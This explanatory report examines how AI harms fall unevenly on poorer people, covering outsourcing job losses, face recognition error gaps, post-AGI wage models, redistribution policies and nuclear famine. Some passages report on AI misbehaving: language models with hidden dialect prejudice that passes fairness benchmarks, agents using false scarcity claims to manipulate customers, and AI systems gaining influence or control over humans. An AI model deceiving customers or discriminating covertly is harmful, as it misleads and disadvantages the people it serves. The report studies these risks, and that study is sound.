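Outsourced services are the business most at risk from AI. The Philippines employs about 1.3 million people in call centres and other outsourced work, and India has also built a large industry on it. The foreign companies that send this work abroad may no longer need workers there. One large online freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, particularly in occupations that AI can easily replace. In South Asia, listings for the white-collar jobs that AI is most able to take over fell by about 20%.

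Some research suggests that AI could increase outsourcing overall by making workers in poorer countries more productive, while other studies find no measurable effect. A single platform may also have lost business for reasons specific to that platform.

Such jobs are few, but they matter because poor countries have few other good ones. In Kenya, finance, professional services and information technology provided only 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019. Clerical work also helped many women into paid employment in countries that are now rich. Gmyrek and colleagues worry that AI will remove this route into work in poorer countries before many people have been able to use it. A poor family that had put a daughter through school would then lose the kind of job it was counting on, but statistics would not count her as displaced because she had never held the job.

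A smaller percentage of jobs is at risk in developing countries, but about 80% of the world's workers live there, according to the World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*. So of every 100 workers in the world, roughly 3.6 have a job in a developing country that AI could automate (4.5% of 80), compared with 2.8 in a rich country (14.2% of 20). The calculation is crude, because the percentages are averages across countries of very different sizes, but it suggests that more than half of the people whose jobs are at risk live outside rich countries.

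That is still far less than 80%, so workers in developing countries are under-represented among those at risk, and the poorest of them, who mostly farm, trade or do manual work, are hardly among them. But the World Bank notes that social insurance generally covers few people in developing countries, so a clerk there who loses a job often has to rely on savings or relatives. A clerk in a rich country is more likely to lose the job, but can more often claim unemployment benefit. Nobody has compared how much income people in poor and rich countries lose after AI displaces them, so it is not yet possible to say which group will suffer more in total.

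## Would more capable AI remove today's harms or enlarge them?

The forum commenter knew of no reason why AGI would break the pattern of harm to the underprivileged, but a pattern can end for reasons people don't foresee. A handloom weaver in 1805 might have known of no reason why better machines would stop raising weavers' pay, yet that pay soon collapsed.

Whether the pattern would extend to more capable AI depends on what causes today's harms. One way to investigate the causes is to imagine software that does its assigned task perfectly and ask who would still be hurt.

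| Cause of harm | Example | Effect of much more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | A face search picks out the wrong person | Fewer errors per use, though wider use can cancel the gain |
| Skewed data | The training data contain few faces from one group | Uncertain: the bias can shrink, grow or become harder to see |
| The deployer's purpose | An agency wants to recover money whatever the cost to claimants | The harm remains, and the software may do it more efficiently |
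| Lack of redress | Someone can't find out about a decision or contest it | The harm remains unless the law or the agency changes |
| Unequal access | Only some people can afford the best AI | Depends on prices and on what the AI is used for |

Most real cases have several causes. A more capable program than Robodebt's would have accounted for the fact that people on benefits rarely earn the same amount every fortnight. But some senior officials knew that the scheme was probably unlawful and covered this up, so better software would probably not have stopped them. The American hospital algorithm predicted patients' costs, which was the wrong target, so even perfect predictions would have ranked Black patients too low.

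### Errors in face recognition

Face recognition offers the best test of whether accuracy helps, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has measured hundreds of algorithms over many years. NIST found that search accuracy improved 20-fold between 2014 and 2018, according to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists reports that error rates fell further between 2020 and 2025, by a factor of three for comparing two good portraits and a factor of five for searching a collection of mugshots.

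In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) describes adding a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people and having ten algorithms search for it using other photographs of himself. The algorithms ranked the portrait first even when the search photograph, from 2014, showed him in full profile.

These gains are mostly in missed matches, whereas wrongful arrests come from false matches. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. In its portrait test, NIST sets the threshold so that an algorithm wrongly matches two different people about once in 33,000 comparisons, then counts how many true matches the algorithm misses. A police force that buys a better algorithm can raise the threshold to accuse fewer innocent people, or leave it unchanged and find more suspects.

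In many investigations, Grother explains, the search has no threshold, and the software returns a fixed number of candidates however low their scores. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent, so the false alarm rate in such cases is 100%. Better software can't change that, because the police have asked for a list of names whether or not there is a good match.

Groups also differ most in their rates of false matches. In a 2019 study, NIST tested algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people and recorded each person's age, sex, and race or country of birth. When it announced the results, NIST said the most accurate algorithms could be expected to show smaller differences between groups. A later NIST report confirmed that large differences persisted across algorithms, according to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026).

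The Federation of American Scientists calculated how much the false match rates of face recognition algorithms differed between demographic groups in March 2025. The best algorithm produced 358 times as many false matches for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, or about one comparison in 50 instead of one in 15,000. Among the ten best algorithms, the rate was on average 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as high for women as for men.

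The figure of 358 is unreliable because it compares two small groups, and a few photographs filed under the wrong name can create apparent false matches. The chief scientist of one face recognition company says the difference between racial groups is a factor of about 1.5 in practice. But the company benefits from a low number, and the gap in NIST's data also appears between larger groups. In Grother's example, one algorithm confused two young men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two born in Ghana about once in 1,550.

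Whether accuracy helps the worse-served group depends on how people count, and on how much the police use the software. Here is an invented example in which a new algorithm makes a tenth as many errors for everyone:

| | Old algorithm | New algorithm, same use | New algorithm, 20 times the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches per group | 1 million | 1 million | 20 million |
| False matches, group A | 100 | 10 | 200 |
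| False matches, group B | 400 | 40 | 800 |
| Extra false matches in group B | 300 | 30 | 600 |

Group B has four times as many false matches as group A in every column. If use stays the same, the new algorithm saves 360 people in group B and 90 in group A from a false match, so the group with more errors gains more. If use grows to 20 times its current level, both groups are worse off than before. That is a real possibility because accurate software encourages wider use.

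The ratio doesn't have to stay the same either. The Federation of American Scientists compared successive algorithms from eight leading companies and found that gaps by region of birth, sex and age had narrowed for three (Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing) and widened for SenseTime, with mixed results for the other four. If higher accuracy narrowed the gaps by itself, they should have narrowed for all eight. The companies' efforts probably matter more, and one company's chief scientist said that NIST's measurements had helped the company find and reduce differences between racial groups.

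These tests use fairly good photographs. The algorithm that did best on mugshots missed about one match in 500 on them, but about one in 30 when comparing visa photographs with pictures taken at a kiosk. Surveillance footage is harder still, and few collections of it record who the people are, so *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) used computer-generated faces. False matches tended to be more common for Black people, especially Black women. As the images got worse, this gap narrowed, but the gap in missed matches widened.

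Without face recognition software, a person usually has to judge the same blurry picture. Grother says algorithms are far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, particularly when the person is tired, untrained or looking at an unfamiliar ethnic group. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) adds that bias is easier to measure and correct in an algorithm than in a human operator. Software with unequal error rates could therefore still be an improvement for the people it serves worst. But they won't benefit if the local police still use an old version, which Grother lists as a risk.

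### Skewed data

An algorithm trained on few faces from a group may not learn to tell its members apart. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives this as one reason for unequal rates of false matches. Such gaps can close quickly when a company tries to close them. In 2018 the study *Gender Shades* found that software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph did much worse on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men. Microsoft, whose software was among those tested, balanced its training data and soon greatly improved its results for Black women.

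Training a system on equal numbers of faces from each racial group doesn't always make it equally accurate for all of them. One collection contained as many Asian and Indian faces as African and white ones, but the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the picture. The Federation of American Scientists reports that balanced data still produced unequal accuracy in some experiments.

Language models are harder to correct, because they learn from more text than anyone could check. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's prejudice depends on how someone asks about it. They gave models texts in African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak, and in standard American English. Without mentioning race, they asked the models to judge each text's writer. The models gave speakers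 of African American English less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death.

Larger models understood the dialect better and expressed less prejudice when the question mentioned Black people openly, but their hidden prejudice against its speakers was stronger. Training with human feedback, which developers use to make models more polite and helpful, taught the models to avoid open racism but left the hidden prejudice in place.

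The study's models included GPT-2 and GPT-4, which newer ones have since replaced, so the finding can't establish how a 2026 model behaves. But it is good evidence that a model can become more capable and more polite without becoming fairer. It also affects how to read the fairness scores in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. A common test called BBQ describes two people, such as an old man and a young one, and asks which of them did something when the text doesn't include that information. A fair model answers that it can't tell. A model could get a nearly perfect score on such questions and still rate a job applicant lower for writing in dialect. To detect that bias, testers need to keep everything the same except the dialect, name or spelling, much as the experiment with invented user biographies changed only the biography.

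### Purpose and redress

Between 2012 and 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, mainly in disproportionately non-white neighbourhoods. Because of false matches, staff followed customers and searched some of them, including an 11-year-old girl. The Federal Trade Commission later banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years. It found that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy, had used poor-quality photographs and had not trained its staff properly.

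Better software would have spared many of these customers, but it would not have changed the company's decision about which neighbourhoods to watch. For some people, greater accuracy is itself harmful. The Chinese government uses face recognition to watch the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and a system that never confused two Uyghurs would make it harder for any of them to avoid the police.

Redress also depends on people and institutions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who named users and the public as most vulnerable to AI's harms, and governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI as most responsible for preventing them. These are opinions, but the problem they describe is plausible, because an organisation has less reason to prevent a harm that falls on somebody else.

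Having a person check the software's results is a weak safeguard, because people tend to trust the software and often can't see its mistakes. Under New York police rules, a face match is only a lead, but officers still arrested a man eight inches taller than the suspect the victim had described. A right to information may protect defendants better. Maryland requires the authorities to tell defence lawyers when face recognition was used in a case, so the lawyers can challenge it. More capable AI doesn't create such a right, and without one a defendant may never learn about the match.

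AI could help people write appeals. But in the Dutch childcare scandal, the agency was already far behind with parents' objections. Software that wrote more and better objections would have added to the backlog unless the agency also became faster or more willing to admit its mistakes.

### Who has the better agents?

AI agents are systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, for example by finding a flat, negotiating the rent and filling in the forms. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents could become a new source of advantage. The advantage would depend on whether a person can get and use an agent at all, how good the agent is, and how many agents the person can run at once.

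Earlier inequalities in technology came mostly from who had the better tools. AI agents differ, in the paper's view, because having many of them is more like directing a workforce, and because they can compete with each other directly. A household that buys a better washing machine doesn't leave its neighbours worse off, but if a landlord's agent negotiates better than the tenant's, the tenant may pay more rent than if neither had one. Companies' agents could also use tricks already common online, such as false claims that stock is running out, faster than any sales staff could.

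More agents don't bring a proportional advantage. Some studies find that adding agents improves results, especially on harder tasks, but the gains can fall off sharply when the agents are very alike, because their work overlaps. Several cheaper agents can outperform one better agent if they differ enough, so a person of modest means might do nearly as well as a rich one at some tasks.

Sharp and colleagues also argue that the opposite could happen. If prices keep falling, agents could give poor people help that used to require a lawyer or an accountant. They could find the benefits someone is entitled to and complete the applications, which would help lower-income people most because such paperwork burdens them disproportionately. They could also compare prices and point out deceptive offers. Sharp and colleagues discuss a proposal called universal basic agency, which would entitle every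 citizen to a useful agent, even if others could buy better ones.

More capable AI could remove some of today's harms and enlarge others, depending on the task. A widow claiming a pension that the law already grants her needs only an adequate agent, and it doesn't matter that a millionaire has a better one. When twenty people want the same flat, or a company and its customer bargain over a price, the result depends on whose agent is better. Cheap agents would reduce inequality in the first kind of task but might do little about it in the second.

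People with few other sources of help would depend on their agents more, so a breakdown or a price rise would hurt them more. The studies in which AI helped weaker workers catch up mostly gave people an assistant, and that benefit may disappear if agents do the whole job instead of helping beginners do it.

So far, this framework has few measurements to support it. Sharp and colleagues propose recording how many agents people at each income level use and how much worse free agents perform than paid ones. These figures would show whether the gap is growing.

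### Can smaller harms add up to a catastrophe?

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that his worries about existential risk differed from the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that the harms AI ethics researchers study can also lead to an existential catastrophe.

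In the usual story, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, an extremely capable AI with the wrong goals causes a sudden disaster. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. These disruptions come from different systems, none of which needs to be superhuman or seek power. The disruptions spread because economies, governments and armies depend on one another, and each one makes the next harder to absorb.

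Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to agree on facts. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Few people trust their governments, which watch them closely. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and countries that no longer trust each other drift into wars instead of organising a recovery.

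The idea of a slow catastrophe predates Kasirzadeh's paper. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that evolutionary development could wear away humanity's potential or its core values, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites that warning alongside Kasirzadeh's paper. Kasirzadeh also connects such a catastrophe to the kinds of harm that AI already does, which is the paper's new contribution.

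Kasirzadeh raises the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the world is now far more closely connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and the disruption of supply chains showed. This explains why a crisis could reach everywhere, but it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent, since civilisation survived a pandemic that reached nearly every country.

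Another objection is that the hypothesis is of little use because so many interacting harms are too complicated to predict. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage because it is more realistic, and calls for monitoring and computer simulations. But the paper doesn't give a threshold at which the damage would become critical, and without one, almost any amount of trouble is compatible with the hypothesis. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that slow harms from everyday AI use deserve as much sustained attention as existential ones, but calls its own scenario an illustration, not evidence.

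Expert opinion supports part of the argument. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed put the chance of catastrophic harm from inequality and unemployment by late 2030 at more than 10%, even if governments and companies took practical steps to prevent it. However, a loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, and a bad recession could exceed that without bringing civilisation close to collapse.

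The hypothesis depends on whether damage builds up faster than societies repair it. Societies do repair some of it, as when Australia ended Robodebt and Detroit changed its rules after wrongful arrests. But some of Robodebt's victims are still waiting for compensation, and harm that takes this long to repair can combine with other harms. The early stages of Kasirzadeh's scenario include lost jobs and unfair profiling, which would hurt people with few savings most, even if the final collapse never came.

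Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would watch for harm in different parts of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do with risks to the banking system. To notice harm building up among poor people, these bodies would need to record victims' incomes.

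## What would happen to people without wealth if AI could do all paid work?

People who own little mostly live on what they or their relatives earn by working. If AI and robots could do every paid job, these people would have only what their work could still earn, plus whatever the state or the machines' owners gave them. They could end up poor even if the machines made no mistakes and did exactly what their owners wanted. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that replacing workers with AI will "make a few people much richer and most people poorer". Economists who have modelled such an economy disagree about whether wages would fall.

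### Wages when machines can copy any worker

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, start from a simple equation:

Y = F(K, H + M)

Output (Y) depends on capital (K), such as buildings and vehicles, and on labour, which is the sum of human labour (H) and machine labour (M). The key assumption in adding H and M is that employers don't care whether a person or a machine does the work.

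If a town with 100 delivery vans and 100 drivers gains 100 machine drivers, the vans can run all night, but the new drivers add less than the first hundred did. Because all the drivers are interchangeable, none can earn more than an extra driver adds, so human pay falls. Vans become scarce compared with drivers, so van owners can charge more. Korinek and Stiglitz prove that each small addition of machine labour reduces the income of existing labour by exactly as much as it raises the income of capital owners. The extra output goes to whoever owns the new machine.

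This is the short-run result. In the long run, companies can build more vans as well as more machine drivers, and something nobody can make more of, such as land, limits growth. The owners of that resource get all the gains. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that a government could tax land to compensate workers without slowing the economy, because the tax doesn't reduce the amount of land. It could also tax the windfall on capital that existed before the machines arrived, if it could tell old capital from new. If compensation costs too much, however, workers have good reason to oppose the technology.

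*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) is more optimistic about wages. Its two main assumptions are that computers, controlling robots where necessary, can do any job with enough computing power ("compute"), and that compute keeps growing without limit. Restrepo also distinguishes essential work, such as producing energy, which the economy must expand to keep growing, from work that it need not expand, such as hospitality or crafts. In the model, machines eventually do all the essential work, sometimes alongside people. People alone may still do some of the rest.

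In this economy nobody pays a worker more than a computer would cost to do the same job. If a year of a bookkeeper's work takes $20,000 of compute, the bookkeeper can earn at most $20,000. But compute has other valuable uses, so its price doesn't fall to zero and neither does the bookkeeper's pay. Output keeps growing while wages level off, so labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all computers together can perform about 10²¹, equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If total computing power reached 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which Restrepo cites as a possible long-run figure, human work would be a negligible part of the economy.

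Total wages in this model are never lower than they were before AGI. Suppose a small cross-section of workers moved to a zone without AGI, where they worked as people used to and produced as much as before. In a competitive economy, people earn what they add to output, so if wages elsewhere had fallen below that level, the move would increase total output. But such an economy already produces as much as it can, so wages can't have fallen that far. The proof covers workers as a group, and some of them could still lose.

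The proof also requires that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production needs land too, the people in the zone have to outbid data centres for it. Restrepo replies that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of the population as a whole, but tenants own no land, so they could lose while landlords gained more than enough to raise the total.

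The two models therefore differ mainly in whether workers need something scarce that other people own. Korinek and Stiglitz assume they do, which seems more realistic, at least until AGI has greatly increased the supply of energy and usable land, as Restrepo thinks it could. Falling wages are plausible but not certain. One host of the podcast Empiricrafting, discussing Restrepo's paper, put the chance that real wages would be higher a century after AGI at 71%, and the other host wouldn't give a number.

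Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo expects most human work to escape automation because it isn't important enough to replace. His paper presents this only as a possibility, and keeping these jobs would do little for workers' pay. In the model, people keep these jobs because they cost less than the compute that would replace them.

Wages also depend on how the change happens. If compute is scarce, companies automate gradually and total wages rise during the transition. If compute is plentiful and companies are waiting for better algorithms, an occupation can lose much of its value as soon as somebody works out how to automate it, while people whose tasks machines can't do yet would earn unusually high pay. A worker without savings would find the second kind of transition much harder, even if wages ended up at the same level.

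### How much would compensation cost?

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers get 60 and the owners of property, such as land, companies and machines, get 40. AI then doubles output to 200, but total wages fall to 20.

| | Before AI | After AI | After AI, with a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Transfer to workers | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Income left to property owners | 40 | 180 | 140 |
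| Total output | 100 | 200 | 200 |

A household that lives entirely on wages loses two thirds of its income, even though the country's output has doubled. A transfer of 40 from owners to workers, a fifth of the new output, would restore that income. The owners would still have 140, three and a half times as much as before. Workers would get 30% of total income instead of 60%, but nobody would have to be poorer than before.

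Owning even a little property would make a large difference. Before any transfer, income from property rises to 4.5 times its old level, so a household that used to get 84% of its income from wages and 16% from property would have the same income as before, assuming its property did as well as the average. Shares in a chip maker might do much better, and a savings account much worse.

Compensation also becomes easier as output grows. If output reached 1,000 and wages were still 20, the same transfer would take only 4% of output. The owners would hardly notice it, but somebody would still have to persuade or compel them to pay.

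### Who could demand the transfer?

Governments and companies now have practical reasons to look after people. The Intelligence Curse points out that a government needs productive citizens for its economy and army, and that a company that treats skilled staff badly loses them to competitors. If AI did the work, both could manage without most people. It compares this to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse governments. It also cites the historian Ian Morris, who argues that nearly all farming societies became rigidly hierarchical, while industrial states needed educated workers and enough freedom for scientists and entrepreneurs.

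*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, makes a similar argument and extends it to soldiers and police. Even a dictator depends on people to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse to harm the communities they come from. Automated forces would not refuse, and automated surveillance could stop a protest before it began. Ordinary people could lose their bargaining position this way even if nobody planned to seize power. The paper is mostly about AI systems gaining influence at the expense of all humans, but this part of the argument also applies if a few people own machines that obey them.

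*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) applies the argument to basic income. European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because they feared strikes and revolution. Owners of automated factories would have less reason to fear either. They might even stop trading with everyone else. A family that owns a car factory pays tax when it sells cars and when it pays its staff. If it used the factory to build robots for itself, and the robots grew its food, there would be no sales or wages to tax.

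Carvalho presents this as a worst case, and it seems unlikely that many families could make their own medicines and computer chips. A government could also tax the factory itself, even if it sold nothing. The more general point about bargaining power is harder to dismiss.

Oil states give this concern some support, but not all of them turn out badly. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund. Norway still relies on its citizens' work and taxes, though, so it can't show how a government would behave if it needed neither.

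In a democracy, people without jobs would also still have votes, and there would be a great many of them. Pensioners are an encouraging example of people who have kept a good deal of political influence after employers stopped needing them. Poverty among older Americans fell from 30% to 13% between 1967 and 2000, and Carvalho cites research that attributes the whole fall to higher Social Security benefits. Carvalho also thinks welfare states are unaffordable in their present form but politically almost impossible to dismantle.

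Displaced workers might be in a weaker position than pensioners. Most voters expect to be old one day, and today's workers pay much of the cost of pensions. If wages shrank, income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed support, so the welfare state would need a new source of money. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that voting may achieve less if officials rely on AI to write and interpret laws that citizens can't understand.

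Redistribution could make people more dependent on the state. In the example above, wage earners would get two thirds of their income from the transfer. A government that no longer needed their taxes could threaten to withhold the transfer from its critics. Kulveit and colleagues think redistribution would move the problem from the economy to the state, because people would be safe only as long as the state continued to serve them.

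AI could make medical advice and tutoring very cheap, which would help poor people a great deal. Some people expect goods in general to become so cheap that income will hardly matter, but tenants would still need money for rent. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) lists energy, land, minerals and compute among the things that may stay scarce. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI companies could outbid people for land and energy, making necessities more expensive while entertainment cost almost nothing.

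A more modest version of the abundance argument is that even slightly generous owners would provide for everyone, because a small share of an enormous output would be enough. That may be right, but rich countries give well under 1% of their national income in foreign aid, which suggests that people can be very rich and still give little to strangers. The Intelligence Curse accepts that abundance could keep people comfortable, but doubts that this would last if they had no power to defend it.

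Voting looks like the best of these protections. It would probably work better while employers and governments still need people, which is a reason to settle who owns the machines before AI can do most jobs.

### Which policies would reduce inequality?

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares policies for when AI is only a tool, when it does some essential tasks by itself, and when it does all of them. The paper assumes that production needs both mental work and physical capital, including chips and robots, and that neither can fully replace the other.

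As long as some essential tasks require people, human work stays scarce and keeps a stable share of income in the long run. Once AI can do all the essential tasks, people can copy the software without limit, and the hardware to run it becomes the scarce resource. The share of income going to owners of physical capital then approaches 100%. That capital is very unequally distributed. The US Gini coefficient, where 0 means complete equality and 1 means one person has everything, is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares.

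The table gives the long-run effects of each policy. The researchers assume that the government distributes the revenue from every tax, and from the permits, as a universal basic income, an equal and regular payment to everyone.

| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Falls | Falls | It fails if people can sell their shares |
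| Tax on capital, including chips and robots | Unchanged | Falls | Owners may move capital abroad |
| Permits to build chips and robots | Unchanged | Falls | The government must monitor construction |
| Tax on land or energy | Unchanged | Probably falls, but less | Natural resources earn a small share of income |
| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Probably falls, but less | It misses output that AI uses for other purposes |
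| Tax on the use of AI software | Unchanged | Unchanged | The software's share of income shrinks |

These effects have the same direction in all three situations, but they matter most under full automation. If AI is a tool or automates only some work, most people can still earn a living, whereas under full automation the distribution of income depends almost entirely on who owns capital and how the government taxes it. A tax on AI software could reduce inequality more than a capital tax at first, because so few people own the leading AI companies, but it would lose its effect later. Consumption taxes may also suit the transition better than the final stage.

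Basic income alone doesn't change inequality by the measure Growiec and colleagues use, because an equal payment to everyone leaves the gaps between people unchanged. The tax that pays for it closes the gaps. The payment would still greatly help someone with no other income, but it would have to grow with profits, and owners of capital would have a reason to lobby for slower increases.

Universal basic capital instead gives everyone an equal claim on company profits. These claims grow automatically with the economy, and Growiec and colleagues expect them to be harder to evade than a tax. Universal basic capital therefore addresses the worry about dependence better, but not completely, because a government could still confiscate the shares.

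Growiec and colleagues' results also cast doubt on Korinek and Stiglitz's idea of compensating workers mainly through a land tax. Natural resources currently account for less than 5% of income, according to research that Growiec and colleagues cite, whereas the transfer in the worked example takes 20%. A land tax would raise enough only if landowners' share of income grew substantially.

The model gives no tax rates or amounts, and the finding about AI software depends on hardware being the main shortage. If a few companies could keep charging high prices for their AI software, taxing it would remain useful. The paper also doesn't explain how governments would get these policies passed. No country has introduced a permanent universal basic income, and capital taxes may require international agreement to stop owners from moving their wealth abroad.

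### Countries with no AI companies to tax

A transfer from American shareholders to American workers would not help a clerk in Nairobi. Carvalho explains why other governments would struggle to tax a foreign AI company. The company can register its intellectual property in a tax haven and have its local branches pay large fees for using it, so that they report little profit. A government could tax consumption instead, but such taxes fall hardest on the poor and raise little money if most people have lost their incomes. Growiec and colleagues mention the more promising idea of basing companies' contributions on their sales in each country.

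When foreigners own the machines, ordinary inequality statistics can mislead. In Growiec and colleagues' model, inequality within a country may fall, but only because profits go abroad and leave the country as a whole with less income.

Carvalho thinks the outcome could be milder if advanced AI turns out to be cheap. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model whose weights anyone could download, shortly after reporting that it had trained a related model for under $6 million. If such models continue to keep up with the leading ones, countries could run their own AI and depend less on a few foreign companies. Their governments and employers might still lose interest in people whose work they didn't need, no matter who sold the AI.

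Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, think the poorest workers could suffer before machines can replace them. They expect AI systems to increasingly decide who gets loans, insurance and contracts, and to favour people whose identity and transactions the systems can check digitally. A street trader who deals in cash has few digital records. If a lender's software turns her down, her business stays small and she produces even fewer records, which makes the next refusal more likely. She keeps her work but is cut off from the growing part of the economy. Richer people in the same country, with bank accounts and foreign contacts, would stay connected.

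The paper does not test this hypothesis, and technology can also make poor people more visible. For instance, M-PESA payments leave a record that a lender could use to judge whether a trader is likely to repay. Much depends on whether lenders and governments think including people with little money is worth the effort.

Lechuga López and Lara also describe an extreme outcome in which the world economy no longer needs workers in poor countries. They argue that colonial rulers exploited people brutally but depended on their labour. With AGI, rich countries might want only poor countries' land and minerals.

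Carvalho sees colonialism as the closest precedent, for a different reason. Colonial governments took indigenous peoples' land and children and suppressed their customs, which left many communities without the skills and role models they needed to live as before or to adapt. Carvalho fears that AI could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. If software outperforms 85% of programmers, fewer students will bother to learn programming, so the next generation of programmers will be less skilled and employers will have even more reason to use the software.

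The comparison seems exaggerated for workers in rich democracies, who face no conquest and can vote for the government that taxes the AI companies. It fits people in poor countries better. A Kenyan can't vote in the United States or China, where most of the leading AI companies are based, and Kenya's government would have little to bargain with if those countries didn't need Kenyan workers or customers.

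### Would the poor still fare worst?

If machines could do every job, a surgeon's salary would be no safer than a cleaner's, and it might fall further. If the surgeon's pay dropped from $200,000 to $20,000 and the cleaner's from $25,000 to $20,000, the surgeon would lose 90% and the cleaner 20%. Cleaners might also keep their pay for longer, because robots that can clean a hospital may arrive later than software that can plan an operation.

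The loss of wages would threaten everyone who lives on them and owns little, including former professionals with large mortgages, so the forum commenter's claim that people suffer more the lower they stand in society doesn't hold here. Within that group, people who were already poor would be the most vulnerable. The surgeon probably has a pension fund that owns shares, while the cleaner may have no savings. This difference would matter most if compensation came late, as it did for Robodebt's victims.

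However, the poor could benefit from so many professionals losing their jobs too. Lawyers, managers and civil servants know how to organise a campaign, and they would be demanding the same payments as cleaners. Payments to everyone who needed them would have far more influential supporters than today's benefits for the poor do. But those supporters would mostly live in rich countries and would have little reason to demand payments for people abroad.

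## Would an AI catastrophe strike everyone alike?

If AI caused human extinction, rich people would die along with everyone else. The people who replied in the 2022 discussion that AGI would endanger everyone were right about that case. Their argument also applies to some disasters that people would survive, because most of what protects the rich depends on other people's cooperation. A bank balance is a bank's promise to pay, and a title deed has value only because courts and police enforce it. If an AI took permanent control of the world and disregarded such promises, rich and poor people could be equally helpless.

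The argument is weaker if markets, governments and hospitals keep partly working, because people with money can then still pay for food, treatment and escape. AI has not yet caused a disaster on that scale, so the best evidence comes from other kinds of disaster. The replies compared AGI to nuclear war, and researchers have modelled in some detail who would starve after one.

### Famine after a nuclear war

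Nuclear weapons would set cities on fire, and the soot would rise into the upper atmosphere, spread around the world and block sunlight for years. Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues modelled how far temperatures, harvests and fish catches would fall. They then calculated how much food each country would have in the second year, once its stores were gone, if countries stopped trading food.

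In their model, a war between India and Pakistan with 500 weapons produces 47 million tonnes of soot, kills 164 million people directly and leaves 2.5 billion without food. A war between Russia and the United States and its allies produces 150 million tonnes of soot and leaves more than 5 billion people without food, out of the 6.7 billion in the model. The table shows how much less food some countries would have in the second year if people kept feeding livestock as they do now.

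| Country | 47 million tonnes of soot | 150 million tonnes of soot |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −86.3% | −98.8% |
| United Kingdom | −72.2% | −89.0% |
| France | −29.4% | −98.3% |
| North Korea | −99.2% | −99.9% |
| India | −21.6% | −66.8% |
| Pakistan | −19.9% | −85.3% |
| World | −49.2% | −81.3% |

Income explains little of the difference between countries. Harvests would shrink most at high northern latitudes, so Britain would lose a larger share of its food than India, as Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* points out. The figures leave out the damage from the bombs themselves, which would make the first war far worse for India and Pakistan than the table suggests. Australia would do better than almost anywhere because the wheat it relies on would still grow fairly well there. After the larger war, fewer than a quarter of the people in most countries would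 survive the second year. The comparison with a full nuclear war therefore supports the view that privilege would offer little protection.

Smaller wars would harm countries less equally. The United States feeds a lot of grain to animals. After a war that produced 16 million tonnes of soot, its food supply would fall by 46% if it kept doing this, but by less than 1% if people ate half of that grain instead. Countries where people already eat most of the grain have no such reserve.

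If a nuclear war put 5 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, the world would still produce enough food for everyone, but about 255 million people would go without because trade had stopped. African and Middle Eastern countries that import much of their food would suffer severely. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* adds that industry in the bombed countries would produce far less, so farmers elsewhere could also run short of fertiliser and pesticides.

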